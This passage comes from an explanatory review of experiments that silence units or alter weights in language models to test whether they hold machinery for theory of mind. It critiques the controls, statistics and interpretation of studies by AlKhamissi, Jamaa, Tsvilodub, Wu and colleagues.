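Silencing the selected units was no more harmful than silencing random ones, on average across false-belief and true-belief questions. It lowered accuracy on false-belief questions a little more than silencing random units did, but it slightly raised accuracy on true-belief questions.

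This pattern would arise if a damaged model tended to name the object's current location, which is the wrong answer only when the belief is false. Phi-3.5-mini nearly always did so. Silencing the selected units lowered its accuracy from 51% to 18% on false beliefs and raised it from 86% to 98% on true ones. Silencing random units had almost the same effect, with scores of 18% and 97%. A drop on false-belief questions alone is therefore poor evidence that the silenced units are responsible for beliefs, because general damage can also make a model name the object's real location.

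Of the four models with apparent specialisation, Llama-2-13B no longer shows it when both kinds of question are counted. Its average accuracy was 59.6% with the selected units silenced and 59.0% with random ones silenced. In the other three, silencing the selected units still lowered average accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points more than silencing random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, silencing random units did far more harm, reducing accuracy on false beliefs from 82% to 47%, while silencing the selected units reduced it only to 77%. The researchers used just three random sets per model, too few to estimate how often silencing random units would match the effect in the three models that seem to support specialisation.

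In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues used a similar localiser approach to find units for 67 phenomena of English grammar in seven models. These units responded consistently across sentences and causally supported the models' performance. Localisers can therefore find units for something as narrow as a grammatical rule, not only for a contrast as crude as sentences against gibberish, so the mixed result for theory of mind needs another explanation. Ten stories of each kind may be too few, or the models may not have units that serve theory of mind in particular.

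### Arithmetic units did more damage than belief units

A follow-up with larger models had more negative results. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used the same 20 stories on 11 language models with up to 72 billion weights. Besides the false-belief questions from ToMi, they used OpenToM, which has longer and more natural stories, and FANToM, which has conversations that characters join and leave. They also drew 15 random sets of units per model instead of three. Silencing the selected 1% did not lower accuracy significantly more than silencing random units on any of the three benchmarks.

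They then selected units by contrasting hard arithmetic (numbers from 100 to 200) with easy arithmetic (numbers up to 20). Silencing these units hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than silencing the units selected with belief stories. This suggests that answering questions about beliefs depends heavily on units that help with demanding tasks of any kind. However, the arithmetic localiser uses 100 problems of each kind, while the belief localiser uses 10 stories of each kind, so the arithmetic localiser is much more reliable at finding units that really respond differently to the two kinds.

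The study's other control is less informative than it seems. Jamaa and colleagues also silenced the units with the lowest t-values, which they describe as the least involved in the task, and were surprised that this damaged the models too. But the lowest t-values are negative, and a unit with a t-value of −8 distinguishes belief stories from photograph stories as sharply as one with +8. In a brain scan, more activity has a natural meaning, whereas a coordinate of the running vector can be positive or negative and a model can use either sign equally well. The units at the bottom of the ranking may therefore carry as much information about the contrast as those at the top. The evidence against the localiser comes from the comparison with random units, which does not have this problem.

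### A localiser with 1,400 stories

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used far more than 20 stories. The researchers took stories from four brain-imaging studies and had GPT-5 write 100 new ones for each condition, 1,400 in total. They wanted to know whether models use the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which is understanding what speakers mean beyond their literal words, as in irony. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task was correlated (r = 0.68), but models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the correlation alone doesn't show shared machinery. To look for it, the researchers silenced units in 20 models with between 7 and 72 billion weights.

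The stories form four suites:

| Suite | Target texts | Control texts |
|---|---|---|
| LatentBeliefs | False beliefs; desires | Outdated photographs or signs; descriptions of people; descriptions of other things; hidden mechanical causes |
| CommunicativeIntent | Lies; ironic remarks | Literal remarks; irrelevant remarks |
| GameBeliefs | Questions about a player's beliefs or motives in a money game | Questions about the outcome of the same game |
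| MoralIntent | Someone knowingly harms another person | Someone comes to harm through their own accident |

GameBeliefs has the most closely matched target and control items, because both use the same story word for word. Nora has 20 euros and means to offer Ben half, but a glitch records her offer as one euro, and Ben rejects it. The target question is what Ben believes about the offer (that Nora is trying to cheat him), and the control question is how much money he will have (none).

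Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded each unit's activation at the last token before the answer, instead of averaging over the whole text. They kept the units whose t-values were significant after correction for multiple tests, up to the top 1% of the model's units by absolute t-value. For the control ablation, they took the same number of units with t-values closest to zero. This avoids the problem with negative values in the earlier study.

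They built eight localisers by applying two selection rules to the suites. The simple rule pools all the target texts and compares them with all the control texts. They applied it to each of the four suites and to all four together. The strict rule, common in brain imaging, compares every kind of target text with every kind of control text and keeps the lowest t-value. They applied it to LatentBeliefs, to CommunicativeIntent and to the two combined.

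The difference matters most for LatentBeliefs, where the strict rule involves eight comparisons. A unit that responds to any mention of people would be active in both kinds of target text but in only some of the controls, so it could easily pass the simple rule. The strict rule should reject it, because descriptions of people would activate it just as much as false beliefs do. However, the strict rule may be flawed, because the paper's formula ranks units by the absolute value of their lowest t-value. A unit that responded much more to one kind of control text than to the targets would have a strongly negative lowest t-value and would therefore rank high. If the code follows the formula, the strict rule lets in some units it should exclude.

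After each ablation, the model was scored on 19 to 24 tests of theory of mind and pragmatics, chosen because the intact model did better than guessing on them. Few of the theory-of-mind tests resemble the keys story. Many cover emotions, motives or social relationships, and only six of the 20 models were tested on ToMi. BigToM, which was used with all 20, counts an item as correct only if the model answers both the false-belief and true-belief versions correctly, so a model can't gain by always naming the object's real location. The results are therefore less vulnerable to that shortcut than the earlier ones, but they concern social reasoning broadly rather than false beliefs in particular.

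### Most of the damage also occurs in the control

Averaged over all models and localisers, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the following effects. They call an effect credible when its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Effect of silencing the selected units | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fall on theory-of-mind tasks | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Excess over the control ablation, theory of mind | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
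| Fall on pragmatic tasks | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.39 |
| Excess over the control ablation, pragmatics | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Fall on general language benchmarks | 0.13 | −0.10 to 0.35 |
| Fall on pragmatics minus fall on language | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |

The numbers come from a beta regression and are not percentage points. This statistical model for proportions normally uses log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is accuracy. On that scale, a fall of 0.25 takes a model with 70% accuracy from 0.85 to 0.60, which is 64.5% accuracy.

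Since the excess over the control is 0.06, silencing the least responsive units must itself have caused a fall of about 0.19, which would take the same model from 70% to about 66%. Silencing the units chosen with theory-of-mind stories instead would lower that figure by only another 1.4 points or so. The excess is about a quarter of the whole effect (given its interval, anywhere from a twelfth to a little under half). Without the control, the full 5.5-point fall would have looked like the effect of silencing theory-of-mind units.

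The damage in the control has two plausible causes. One is general disruption, because setting 1% of the coordinates to zero puts the running vector into a state that never occurred in training, and zero is not a neutral value for every unit. The other is that the control units also help with theory of mind. A unit whose activity depends on which place James has in mind can have the same average in the target and control stories, so the localiser could classify it among the least responsive. In that case, the excess of 0.06 would understate how much the models rely on units that encode beliefs.

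The control has the same number of units, but the researchers do not describe matching the layers those units come from or their usual level of activity. Activity level matters because zeroing a coordinate that is normally large changes the running vector more than zeroing one that is normally close to zero. Random sets of units from the same layers with similar activity would give a fairer comparison.

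The lack of a credible fall on the language benchmarks is weak evidence that the ablation left language intact. The interval, from −0.10 to 0.35, includes a fall as large as the one on theory-of-mind tasks. It is wide partly because there were only two language benchmarks, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. The last row of the table is a more direct test of specificity, and it does not show that the ablation harmed pragmatics more than language.

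### Three of the eight localisers produce the excess

The averages conceal large differences between the localisers. The table gives the estimates for theory of mind and for language.

| Localiser | Fall on theory of mind | Excess over control (95% interval) | Fall on language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameBeliefs | 0.59 | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | 0.36 |
| LatentBeliefs, simple | 0.34 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) | 0.20 |
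| LatentBeliefs, strict | 0.26 | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.18 |
| All suites, simple | 0.22 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.10 |
| MoralIntent | 0.19 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.08 |
| LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.14 | −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.09) | 0.04 |
| CommunicativeIntent, simple | 0.14 | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) | 0.03 |
| CommunicativeIntent, strict | 0.08 | −0.12 (−0.24 to 0.02) | 0.03 |

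GameBeliefs accounts for nearly all of the average excess; the mean for the other seven localisers is less than 0.01. For five of the eight localisers, silencing the units that respond least to the theory-of-mind stories did more estimated damage, although none of these five differences is credible.

GameBeliefs, whose units have the largest effect on theory of mind, is also the only localiser that credibly lowered scores on the language benchmarks (0.36, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.64). The questions may explain this, because the stories are matched in plot but the answers can differ in form. In the example about Ben, the answer to the target question is a clause about Nora's motives, and the answer to the control question is a sum of money. The activity of a unit that prepares the model to produce a number would differ sharply between the two questions, and the ranking would select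 that unit because it ignores the sign of the difference.

CommunicativeIntent may suffer from a similar problem. Silencing its units lacked the predicted effect, which Tsvilodub and colleagues find puzzling. Every text in this suite ends by asking whether a remark was literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The right answer is always "deceitful" or "ironic" for target texts, and always "literal" or "meaningless" for controls. A unit that merely promotes the word "ironic" just before the model answers would therefore look like one that detects intentions. The selected units are concentrated in the last layers, where a model determines its next word, which fits this explanation. Silencing such units would do little harm on tests with other answers. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it could be tested by giving the target and control texts the same set of right answers.

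LatentBeliefs offers better evidence for units that matter to social reasoning. The effect of its simple version clearly exceeds the control's, and there is no credible effect on language. The strict version should be less vulnerable to irrelevant differences between stories, but its excess over the control is about half as large, and the interval only just excludes zero.

### Reliable selection did not guarantee an effect

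The weak results are not simply due to an unreliable selection of units. Tsvilodub and colleagues split the stories into ten parts, selected units using nine of them, and checked whether these units also responded differently to the target and control texts in the tenth. They repeated this so that each part served once as the test. MoralIntent, GameBeliefs and the localiser with all suites succeeded in at least nine of the ten rounds, and the simple versions of LatentBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent in at least eight. The strict localisers managed between five and seven. (A coding error kept the combined strict localiser out of this analysis.)

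MoralIntent units were among the most consistent in responding to new stories, yet silencing them did no more damage than silencing the least responsive units. A unit can therefore respond reliably to a contrast between social and non-social stories without mattering more than other units for social reasoning. Cross-validation also could not detect the problems with GameBeliefs and CommunicativeIntent. The new texts have the same form as the old ones, so a unit that promotes the word "ironic" would pass every round.

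The units selected by the simple and strict rules overlapped by 50% for LatentBeliefs and 66% for CommunicativeIntent, and the researchers found no credible difference between the two rules' effects. They suggest that the rules may be interchangeable and that a subset of the selected units may cause the damage. The data cannot establish that the rules are interchangeable, however. For LatentBeliefs, the simple rule's advantage over the strict one, measured relative to the control, was 0.10, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.23. The interval includes zero but also differences several times larger than the overall excess of 0.06. Silencing only the shared units, and then only those unique to each rule, would show which units matter.

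Model size made no credible difference either. The effect on theory of mind was 0.15 larger in models above 32 billion weights than in medium-sized ones, but the interval was −0.12 to 0.42. This result is compatible with the finding of Jamali and colleagues that larger models had a greater share of responsive units. The localiser selects only the top 1% of units, so it cannot measure that share, and a model can have more responsive units without depending more on the top 1%.

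### Social reasoning or keeping track of things

In the experiment most relevant to what these units do, reported in an appendix, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models two further kinds of task that do not require reasoning about minds. In the entity-tracking task, the model reads a description of what several boxes contain and must identify the contents of one of them. In the analogy tasks, it must complete an analogy between words or pick which of two stories is more analogous to a third.

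For most localisers, including LatentBeliefs and GameBeliefs, silencing the units selected with stories about beliefs and motives lowered accuracy more on entity tracking than on any other task, including theory of mind. Entity tracking tests whether a model can keep track of, for example, what is in a box. The effect on analogies was smaller or followed a different pattern.

The size of the drop in entity-tracking accuracy may partly reflect the number of possible answers. There are as many answers as boxes, and the prompt allows for seven. A model that starts at 70% and ends up guessing would fall to about 14% with seven options, but only to 50% with two. The same damage can therefore lower accuracy much more on entity tracking than on a two-option question. The result still shows that the damage extends well beyond social tasks.

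Tsvilodub and colleagues read their results as suggestive evidence that models have interconnected "social world models", in which theory of mind and pragmatics share machinery. They accept that both may also rely on entity tracking, in addition to shared social reasoning. The rival explanation is that the shared machinery only tracks who or what is where, with no further social component. Predicting where James will look for the keys requires keeping track of where they were when he left. Many pragmatic tasks also require relating a remark to facts from earlier in a text, such as recognizing that "Great, we'll be early" is ironic because the speaker is stuck in traffic.

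The choice of control texts should help to decide between the two explanations, at least for LatentBeliefs. Stories about outdated photographs require a model to keep an old state separate from a new one, as false-belief stories do, so a unit for tracking changes should respond to both. Descriptions of penguins or raincoats need no such tracking. The simple rule pools all these controls, so it can select units for tracking changes. The strict rule compares beliefs with photographs separately and should exclude those units. Under the rival explanation, the strict rule should therefore produce a smaller excess. The estimate did fall from 0.27 to 0.14, but the difference between the rules is not credible, and some excess remained. Silencing the units selected by the strict rule also affected entity tracking more than theory of mind, which is hard to explain if the rule had excluded the tracking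 units.

On balance, the evidence fits the rival explanation better. That explanation can account for the damage to both social and non-social tasks without assuming a separate social component, which none of the ablations has isolated. General damage alone is less convincing because the ablations impaired analogies less than entity tracking, although the tasks differ in difficulty and number of options.

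Two further experiments could separate the explanations. Researchers could silence the selected units and compare the model's performance on questions about James's belief with its performance on equally hard questions about where the keys really are. They could also build a localiser from texts about boxes, with no people in them, and test whether silencing its units harms theory of mind as much as silencing the LatentBeliefs units does. The arithmetic localiser was a test of this kind, and silencing its non-social units did more harm.

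Other work builds specialised modules into a model from the start, as in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi et al., 2026). Testing such a model could show whether a separate social module is useful, but not whether ordinary training produces one.

### What the 1% figure does not measure

The researchers chose the 1% figure in these studies, so it isn't evidence that theory of mind depends on 1% of a model's units. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the top 1% of units regardless of how many responded to the stories, and Tsvilodub and colleagues kept at most 1%, even when more passed their test. Measuring how concentrated theory of mind is would require silencing increasing numbers of units, in order of their t-values, and comparing the damage at each step with the damage from silencing matched random sets. If theory of mind depends on only a few units, the difference would be large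 after those units were silenced and would grow little after that.

AlKhamissi and colleagues took the only published step in this direction for theory of mind, a second ablation with 2% of the units. Averaged over the ten models and both kinds of ToMi question, accuracy was 56.2% with the selected units silenced and 57.3% with random ones silenced. At 1%, the two figures had been nearly equal. For language, silencing 0.125% of the units was enough to severely impair some models, while silencing the same number of random units had almost no effect. No comparable result has appeared for theory of mind, so either it depends on many more units or these localisers have been selecting the wrong ones.

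## Changing a few sensitive weights

Silencing a unit removes the effect of every weight applied to its output. Wu and colleagues intervened more finely, altering individual weights, at most five in every 100,000. In 13 of the 14 models they tested that use rotary position encoding, the average score on theory-of-mind stories fell by 6 to 23 percentage points. Altering the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect. But the targeted changes lowered scores at least as much on stories about true beliefs as on stories about false ones, and they also made the models worse at copying text and answering exam questions.

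The work came out as a preprint in April 2025, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published it that August as *How large language models encode theory-of-mind*. The detailed scores discussed here are from the preprint. Petrova (2025) describes the same method and findings in *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters*, a news report on the journal version. She also cautions that the analysis focused on a few types of false-belief task, and that other social skills, such as detecting irony, might depend on different weights. The preprint doesn't include this caveat.

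### Scoring weights by their squared gradients

The method needs an estimate of how much each weight matters for a given set of texts. It starts from the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the weights change by small amounts $\delta_i$, the loss $L$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\,\delta_j$$

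Here $g_i$ is the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to weight $i$. The Hessian $H$ contains the curvatures, which describe how the slope for one weight changes as another weight moves. Wu and colleagues simplify this in three steps:

1. They drop the first sum. Late in training the slopes should be close to zero, since otherwise training would still be lowering the loss.
2. They replace the Hessian, which for eight billion weights has about $6 \times 10^{19}$ entries, with an estimate built from products of gradients, the empirical Fisher information matrix.
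3. They ignore all pairs of different weights. This leaves one score per weight, the average of its squared gradient over the $n$ items:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,\delta_i^2, \qquad F_{ii} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} g_{k,i}^2$$

An example with a single weight $w$ shows why squared gradients can stand in for curvature. Suppose $w$ sets the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ that the model answers "drawer" rather than "cabinet". The slope of the loss is $p-1$ when "drawer" is correct and $p$ when "cabinet" is. If "drawer" is correct in a fraction $p$ of cases, the average squared slope is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is also the curvature of the loss.

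The match between squared slopes and curvature depends on the model's probabilities being right, and on these stories they are often wrong. Suppose "drawer" is correct in two stories, and the model gives it a probability of 0.99 in one and 0.10 in the other. The squared slopes are 0.0001 and 0.81, a ratio of 8,100, while the curvatures are 0.0099 and 0.09, a ratio of about nine. The scores therefore depend mostly on stories that the model gets wrong. The slope for those stories is not close to zero, so altering a high-scoring weight could correct an answer as easily as spoil one.

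The score also leaves out how far each weight will move. The formula gives the damage from changing one weight as $\frac{1}{2}F_{ii}\delta_i^2$, but Wu and colleagues select weights by $F_{ii}$ alone. They then set each selected weight to the average of the unselected weights in its matrix. This average is usually close to zero, so a large weight moves much further than a small one. *Optimal Brain Damage*, the 1989 pruning method they cite for the first step, accounts for this by multiplying the curvature by the square of the weight.

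### Two masks and a subtraction

For each matrix, the researchers marked the weights with the highest scores on theory-of-mind items in a mask, a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the matrix. When they altered all the marked weights, the models got worse at theory-of-mind stories, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, also rose significantly. Some of the weights were evidently needed for language in general.

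They therefore made a second mask in the same way from C4, a large collection of web text, and removed its weights from the first. If $m$ is the theory-of-mind mask and $m'$ the general one, the final mask is

$$m'' = m \odot (1 - m')$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A weight stays only if it is in the first mask and not in the second.

This removes fewer weights than it might seem to, because both masks are equally small. Suppose each mask marks 503 of the almost 17 million weights in a query matrix. A weight that ranks 600th for general text is in the top 0.004%, yet it counts as unimportant for general text and can stay in the theory-of-mind set. The remaining weights rank above the cut-off for theory-of-mind text and below it for general text, so it would be wrong to call them "weights for theory of mind but not for language."

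The two kinds of text also differ in ways unrelated to beliefs. Wu and colleagues measured the loss at every token of the web text, but only at the final token of the stories, which belongs to the answer, such as "drawer". To produce "drawer", a model has to retrieve a particular word from earlier in the story, but it can predict most words of ordinary text from the few words before them. A weight that helps to retrieve words from context, whatever the subject, would therefore score higher on the stories than on the web text, and the subtraction would not remove it.

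Also, most of the theory-of-mind items don't involve a false belief. The researchers' own stories follow Kosinski's design, in which a false-belief story and its three controls have eight completions. Four are about the facts, three are about true beliefs and only one is about a false belief. If all eight counted equally, the scores mainly reflect a model's ability to answer simple questions about a short story.

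### How many weights, and where

A query matrix in Llama3-8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. The fraction used for this model was 3 in 100,000, or 503 weights per query matrix and 126 per key matrix, which is smaller. The total over all seven kinds of matrix and 32 layers is about 209,000. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the same model, the fraction was 0.2 in 100,000, or about 34 weights per query matrix and 14,000 in total. These counts are upper limits because the subtraction then removes some of the weights.

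The selected weights also tend to share rows or columns. Wu and colleagues measure this by the rank of the mask, which is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row can be built by scaling and adding the others. A three-by-three mask with three ones in the same row has rank 1, while an equally sparse mask with its ones on the diagonal has rank 3. In Llama3-8B, the average rank is 21.69 for the query masks and 10.5 for the key masks. If 503 ones were scattered at random over a query matrix, the rank would be above 400.

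They also divide the rank by the number of rows or columns that contain any marks, and get 0.58 for the queries. That implies marks in roughly 38 of the 4,096 rows or columns. Each row of the query matrix belongs to one coordinate of the running vector, and each column to one coordinate of the query. The low rank therefore shows that the hundreds of selected weights are attached to a few dozen coordinates, which sparsity alone would not show.

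However, the scoring method tends to produce such a pattern for any text. For a single token, the gradient of the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ is $x_a e_b$, where $x_a$ is the activity of the running vector's coordinate $a$ and $e_b$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the query's coordinate $b$. The squared gradient is $x_a^2 e_b^2$, so if one coordinate is ten times as active as the others, all the scores in its row are 100 times as high, and the row will fill much of the mask. Low rank therefore does not show that the coordinates have anything to do with beliefs. Jamba's query and key masks have even lower rank, yet the procedure failed to damage that model.

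The same formula weakens the researchers' argument for ignoring pairs of weights. They sampled 100 weights from each matrix and found that the entries for single weights were orders of magnitude larger than the entries for pairs. But 100 random weights out of 17 million will rarely share a row or column, whereas the selected weights often do. Weights in the same row share the factor $x_a$, so their gradients can rise and fall together, and the effect of changing them together can differ considerably from the sum of their separate effects. The highest-scoring weights therefore need not form the most damaging set, although the experiment is still valid because it measured the combined effect directly.

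Wu and colleagues suspect that the query and key matrices matter most, because the selected weights are much larger there than in the other matrices. This is plausible, but they altered all seven kinds of matrix together. Altering one kind at a time would show which kinds cause the drops in performance.

### What happened to the scores

The researchers tested the models on Kosinski's set of stories, using the average score over its two false-belief and six true-belief conditions as the main measure. For each model, they tried a range of fractions and reported the most damaging one. The table shows six of their 14 models with rotary position encoding. Its third column gives the average change over the false-belief conditions, and its fourth gives the average change over the true-belief conditions, both in percentage points.

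| Model | Average score | False-belief stories | True-belief controls | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 61.69 → 49.00 | −31.0 | −6.6 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 60.81 → 51.69 | +2.3 | −12.9 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 60.56 → 50.94 | −4.3 | −11.4 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.88 → 47.88 | −37.5 | −10.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 → 43.44 | −30.0 | −21.3 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
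| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.25 → 38.13 | +19.3 | −6.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |

Llama3-8B seems to have lost the ability to deal with false beliefs. Its score on the false-belief version of the popcorn story fell from 66% to 32%, and its score on stories like the one about James's keys fell from 48% to 20%, while its scores on most controls fell much less. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct shows the same pattern, but not all the models do, which weakens the case that these weights serve reasoning about false beliefs.

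But the models most closely related to them show the opposite pattern. The chat version of Llama3-8B improved on the popcorn story, from 87.5% to 96%, while its scores on the controls fell. Llama3.1-8B's scores fell by a total of 77 points across the eight conditions, with only 8.5 of those points coming from the two false-belief conditions. In nine of the 14 models, scores fell more on the controls than on the false-belief stories.

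Averaging the published scores over all 14 models gives the following:

| Format | Condition | Intact | Altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected contents | False belief | 48.5% | 41.6% | −6.9 |
| | Correct label | 76.3% | 65.1% | −11.1 |
| | Informed protagonist | 87.9% | 70.3% | −17.6 |
| | Open container | 57.5% | 42.1% | −15.4 |
| Unexpected transfer | False belief | 33.2% | 22.8% | −10.4 |
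| | No transfer | 58.8% | 50.3% | −8.4 |
| | Informed protagonist | 66.0% | 47.8% | −18.3 |
| | Present protagonist | 29.8% | 24.5% | −5.3 |

Scores fell by an average of 8.7 points in the false-belief conditions and 12.7 points in the true-belief controls. The controls started higher, so a proportional comparison is fairer. By that measure the losses were nearly equal, at 21% of the original score for false beliefs and 20% for true ones. Neither comparison suggests a deficit specific to false beliefs. The largest falls were in the two informed-protagonist conditions, where someone tells the character the truth and the model only has to take account of a sentence near the end of the story.

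The controls involve true beliefs, but a model can pass all of them by naming the keys' real location. The altered models could therefore have passed without a theory of mind, as long as they could still follow the story. The sentence about the real location would test whether they could still follow it, but Wu and colleagues don't report its scores separately.

### Altered models make different mistakes

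In some models, the change looks more like a new bias toward one kind of answer than a loss of ability. In the popcorn story, a model that always answers with what is on the label gets the false-belief and correct-label versions right, but fails when Sam has looked inside or heard the truth from someone else. A model that always answers as if Sam is wrong gets only the false-belief version right.

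| | False belief | Correct label | Informed protagonist | Open container |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +36.0 | +9.0 | −37.0 | −12.5 |
| Naming the label more often | Up | Up | Down | Down |
| Change in Llama3-8B-Instruct | +8.5 | −10.5 | −23.0 | −24.0 |
| Assuming more often that Sam is wrong | Up | Down | Down | Down |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the only model whose average barely changed, but its score on the false-belief version rose from 18.5% to 54.5% and its score in the informed-protagonist condition fell from 77% to 40%. Llama3-8B-Instruct seems to have become too ready to attribute false beliefs, which is nearly the opposite of losing the concept. The patterns fit these explanations but don't prove them, since the researchers did not publish the models' wrong answers.

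It is also unclear how much theory of mind the intact models had. The false-belief and present-protagonist versions of the keys story differ mainly in whether James is watching when Linda moves the keys. If a model ignores this difference and names the drawer equally often in both versions, its two scores can add up to at most 100%. No intact model's total was higher than that, and the average total was 63%. These totals give no evidence that any model took account of whether James was watching, so the drops in score on these stories can hardly show that the models lost that skill.

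The popcorn stories give better evidence because one can add the scores for the false-belief version, in which Sam doesn't look inside the bag, and the open-container version, in which she does. Nine of the 14 intact models had sums above 100%, some only slightly, but Llama3.1-8B-Instruct reached 142.5%. After the change, only Llama3-8B-Instruct was still above 100%. So the altered weights probably helped the models take account of what Sam has seen. But the sums would also fall if the altered models more often answered with neither "popcorn" nor "chocolate". Comparing the probabilities of the two words, as Trott and colleagues did with locations, would distinguish between these explanations.

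Finally, it is unclear how large a difference between conditions must be to mean anything. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), which reuses Kosinski's stories, gives 20 items for each of the two formats, which makes 40 stories per condition with their reversed copies. The published scores are all multiples of 0.5%, as expected from 40 stories run five times each. One story is worth 2.5 points, so a 5-point change in one condition of one model amounts to two stories. The pattern across 14 models is more trustworthy, although several are versions of the same base model.

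### Perplexity and exam questions

Wu and colleagues call the changes in perplexity marginal, but in Llama3-8B it rose from 6.14 to 7.46, an increase of 21%. The intact Llama3.2-3B, which has fewer than half as many weights, has a perplexity of 7.82 and an average score of 50.63% on the stories, compared with 49% for the altered Llama3-8B. The altered model performed about as well as an ordinary smaller model on both measures, so general damage could account for much of the drop in its story score.

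No model showed a large false-belief deficit without damage to its general language ability, as measured by perplexity. The strongest apparent evidence for a false-belief deficit came from Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, whose false-belief scores fell by 30 points or more. These models also had the largest increases in perplexity, between 16% and 21%. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B, perplexity changed by 3% or less, and the false-belief scores changed by +2.3, −4.3 and −8.5 points, respectively.

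Even an unchanged perplexity would be weak evidence that a model's other abilities are intact, because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles. If a model has become worse at retrieving details from earlier in a text, its predictions will worsen only on the few tokens that depend on those details, and the average may hardly change.

The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, the models had to repeat a passage word for word. Most did much worse after their weights were altered, especially with longer passages. The second was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from high-school mathematics to law, with five worked examples shown before each question. Altering the weights lowered most models' scores in most subjects.

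Wu and colleagues argue that the subjects whose scores fell most, such as business ethics, moral scenarios and logical fallacies, are related to theory of mind. They contrast these with global facts and high-school mathematics, where scores fell less or rose, and conclude that the models' long-term memory is largely intact.

This is a weak argument. Spotting a logical fallacy does not require working out what anyone believes, and one could argue after the fact that many of the 57 subjects are related to social reasoning. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so if a model scores barely above that in mathematics, its score there cannot fall much. Subjects also differ in question length, and longer questions require more use of context. Relating the fall in each subject to the model's original score and to question length would show whether anything is left for theory of mind to explain.

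The overall drop in MMLU scores is more informative than how it varies by subject. If altering the weights harms performance on exam questions, the subtraction did not isolate weights that serve only theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar when they silenced units. The units they had selected with stories about beliefs mattered even more for keeping track of the contents of boxes.

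### Random weights are too easy a comparison

Altering randomly chosen weights, in the same fractions, had almost no effect on performance on the stories or on perplexity. This rules out the possibility that changing any few thousand weights would cause the large falls, and makes it unlikely that the falls are just noise.

But random weights differ from the selected ones in more than their low theory-of-mind scores. They would probably have low scores on any other task too. In a query matrix of Llama3-8B, they would be scattered over several hundred rows, whereas the selected weights lie in a few dozen rows or columns. In the query and key matrices, they also tend to be smaller than the selected weights, so replacing them with the average changes them less. If a selected weight has a squared gradient 1,000 times that of a typical weight and is also 10 times as large, then by the formula $\frac{1}{2}F_{ii}\delta_i^2$,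 altering it should do about 100,000 times as much damage. The random control therefore shows that the selected weights matter, but not that they matter for theory of mind in particular, because some weights matter for nearly every task.

A mask from an unrelated task would be a much better comparison, but Wu and colleagues did not make one. They could write short stories without people, in which a box starts with one object and ends up with another, and ask what is in the box. They could then score the weights at the final token, subtract the same general mask and alter the same number of weights. If altering these weights damaged the answers about James as much as the theory-of-mind mask does, the original mask would have captured weights for retrieving words from a story. If each mask mainly damaged performance on its own task, that would be good evidence that some weights serve reasoning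 about minds.

A related problem is that the selection stories and the test stories have the same conditions and the same kind of unfinished sentences. Selection on the first set would pick out a weight that only helps to complete "James will look for the keys in the", and changing that weight would lower the scores on the second. Testing the altered models on false-belief questions in another format, such as conversations that characters join and leave, would show whether the damage extends beyond this template.

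### Choosing the fraction on the test itself

The researchers tried 25 fractions for each model, from 0.2 to 5 in 100,000 in steps of 0.2. They chose the fraction that lowered the score most and reported the fall on the same stories, which exaggerates the effect. If none of the 25 changes did anything, and the measured averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest of 25 independent results would typically be about 4 points below the true score. Selection could therefore account for much of a 6-point fall, as in one of the DeepSeek models, but not much of a 23-point fall. The usual remedy is to choose the fraction with half of the stories and measure the fall with the other half.

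For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, choosing the most damaging of 25 fractions strengthens the null result, because even that fraction lowered the average by only 0.12 points.

The chosen fractions are also irregular. They range from 0.2 to 5, and differ by a factor of 15 between Llama3-8B and its chat version. The largest fraction was the most damaging in only one of the 14 models, although altering more weights might be expected to do more damage. Chance is one possible reason. Another is the subtraction, because a larger fraction also enlarges the general mask, which then removes more weights from the set to be altered. For example, a weight in a query matrix might rank 100th for theory of mind and 300th for general text. At a fraction of 1 in 100,000, each mask marks 168 weights, so this weight is only in the theory-of-mind mask and the researchers alter it. At 3 in 100,000, each mask marks 503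 weights, so the weight is in both and they leave it unchanged. Raising the fraction therefore adds some weights to the altered set and removes others.

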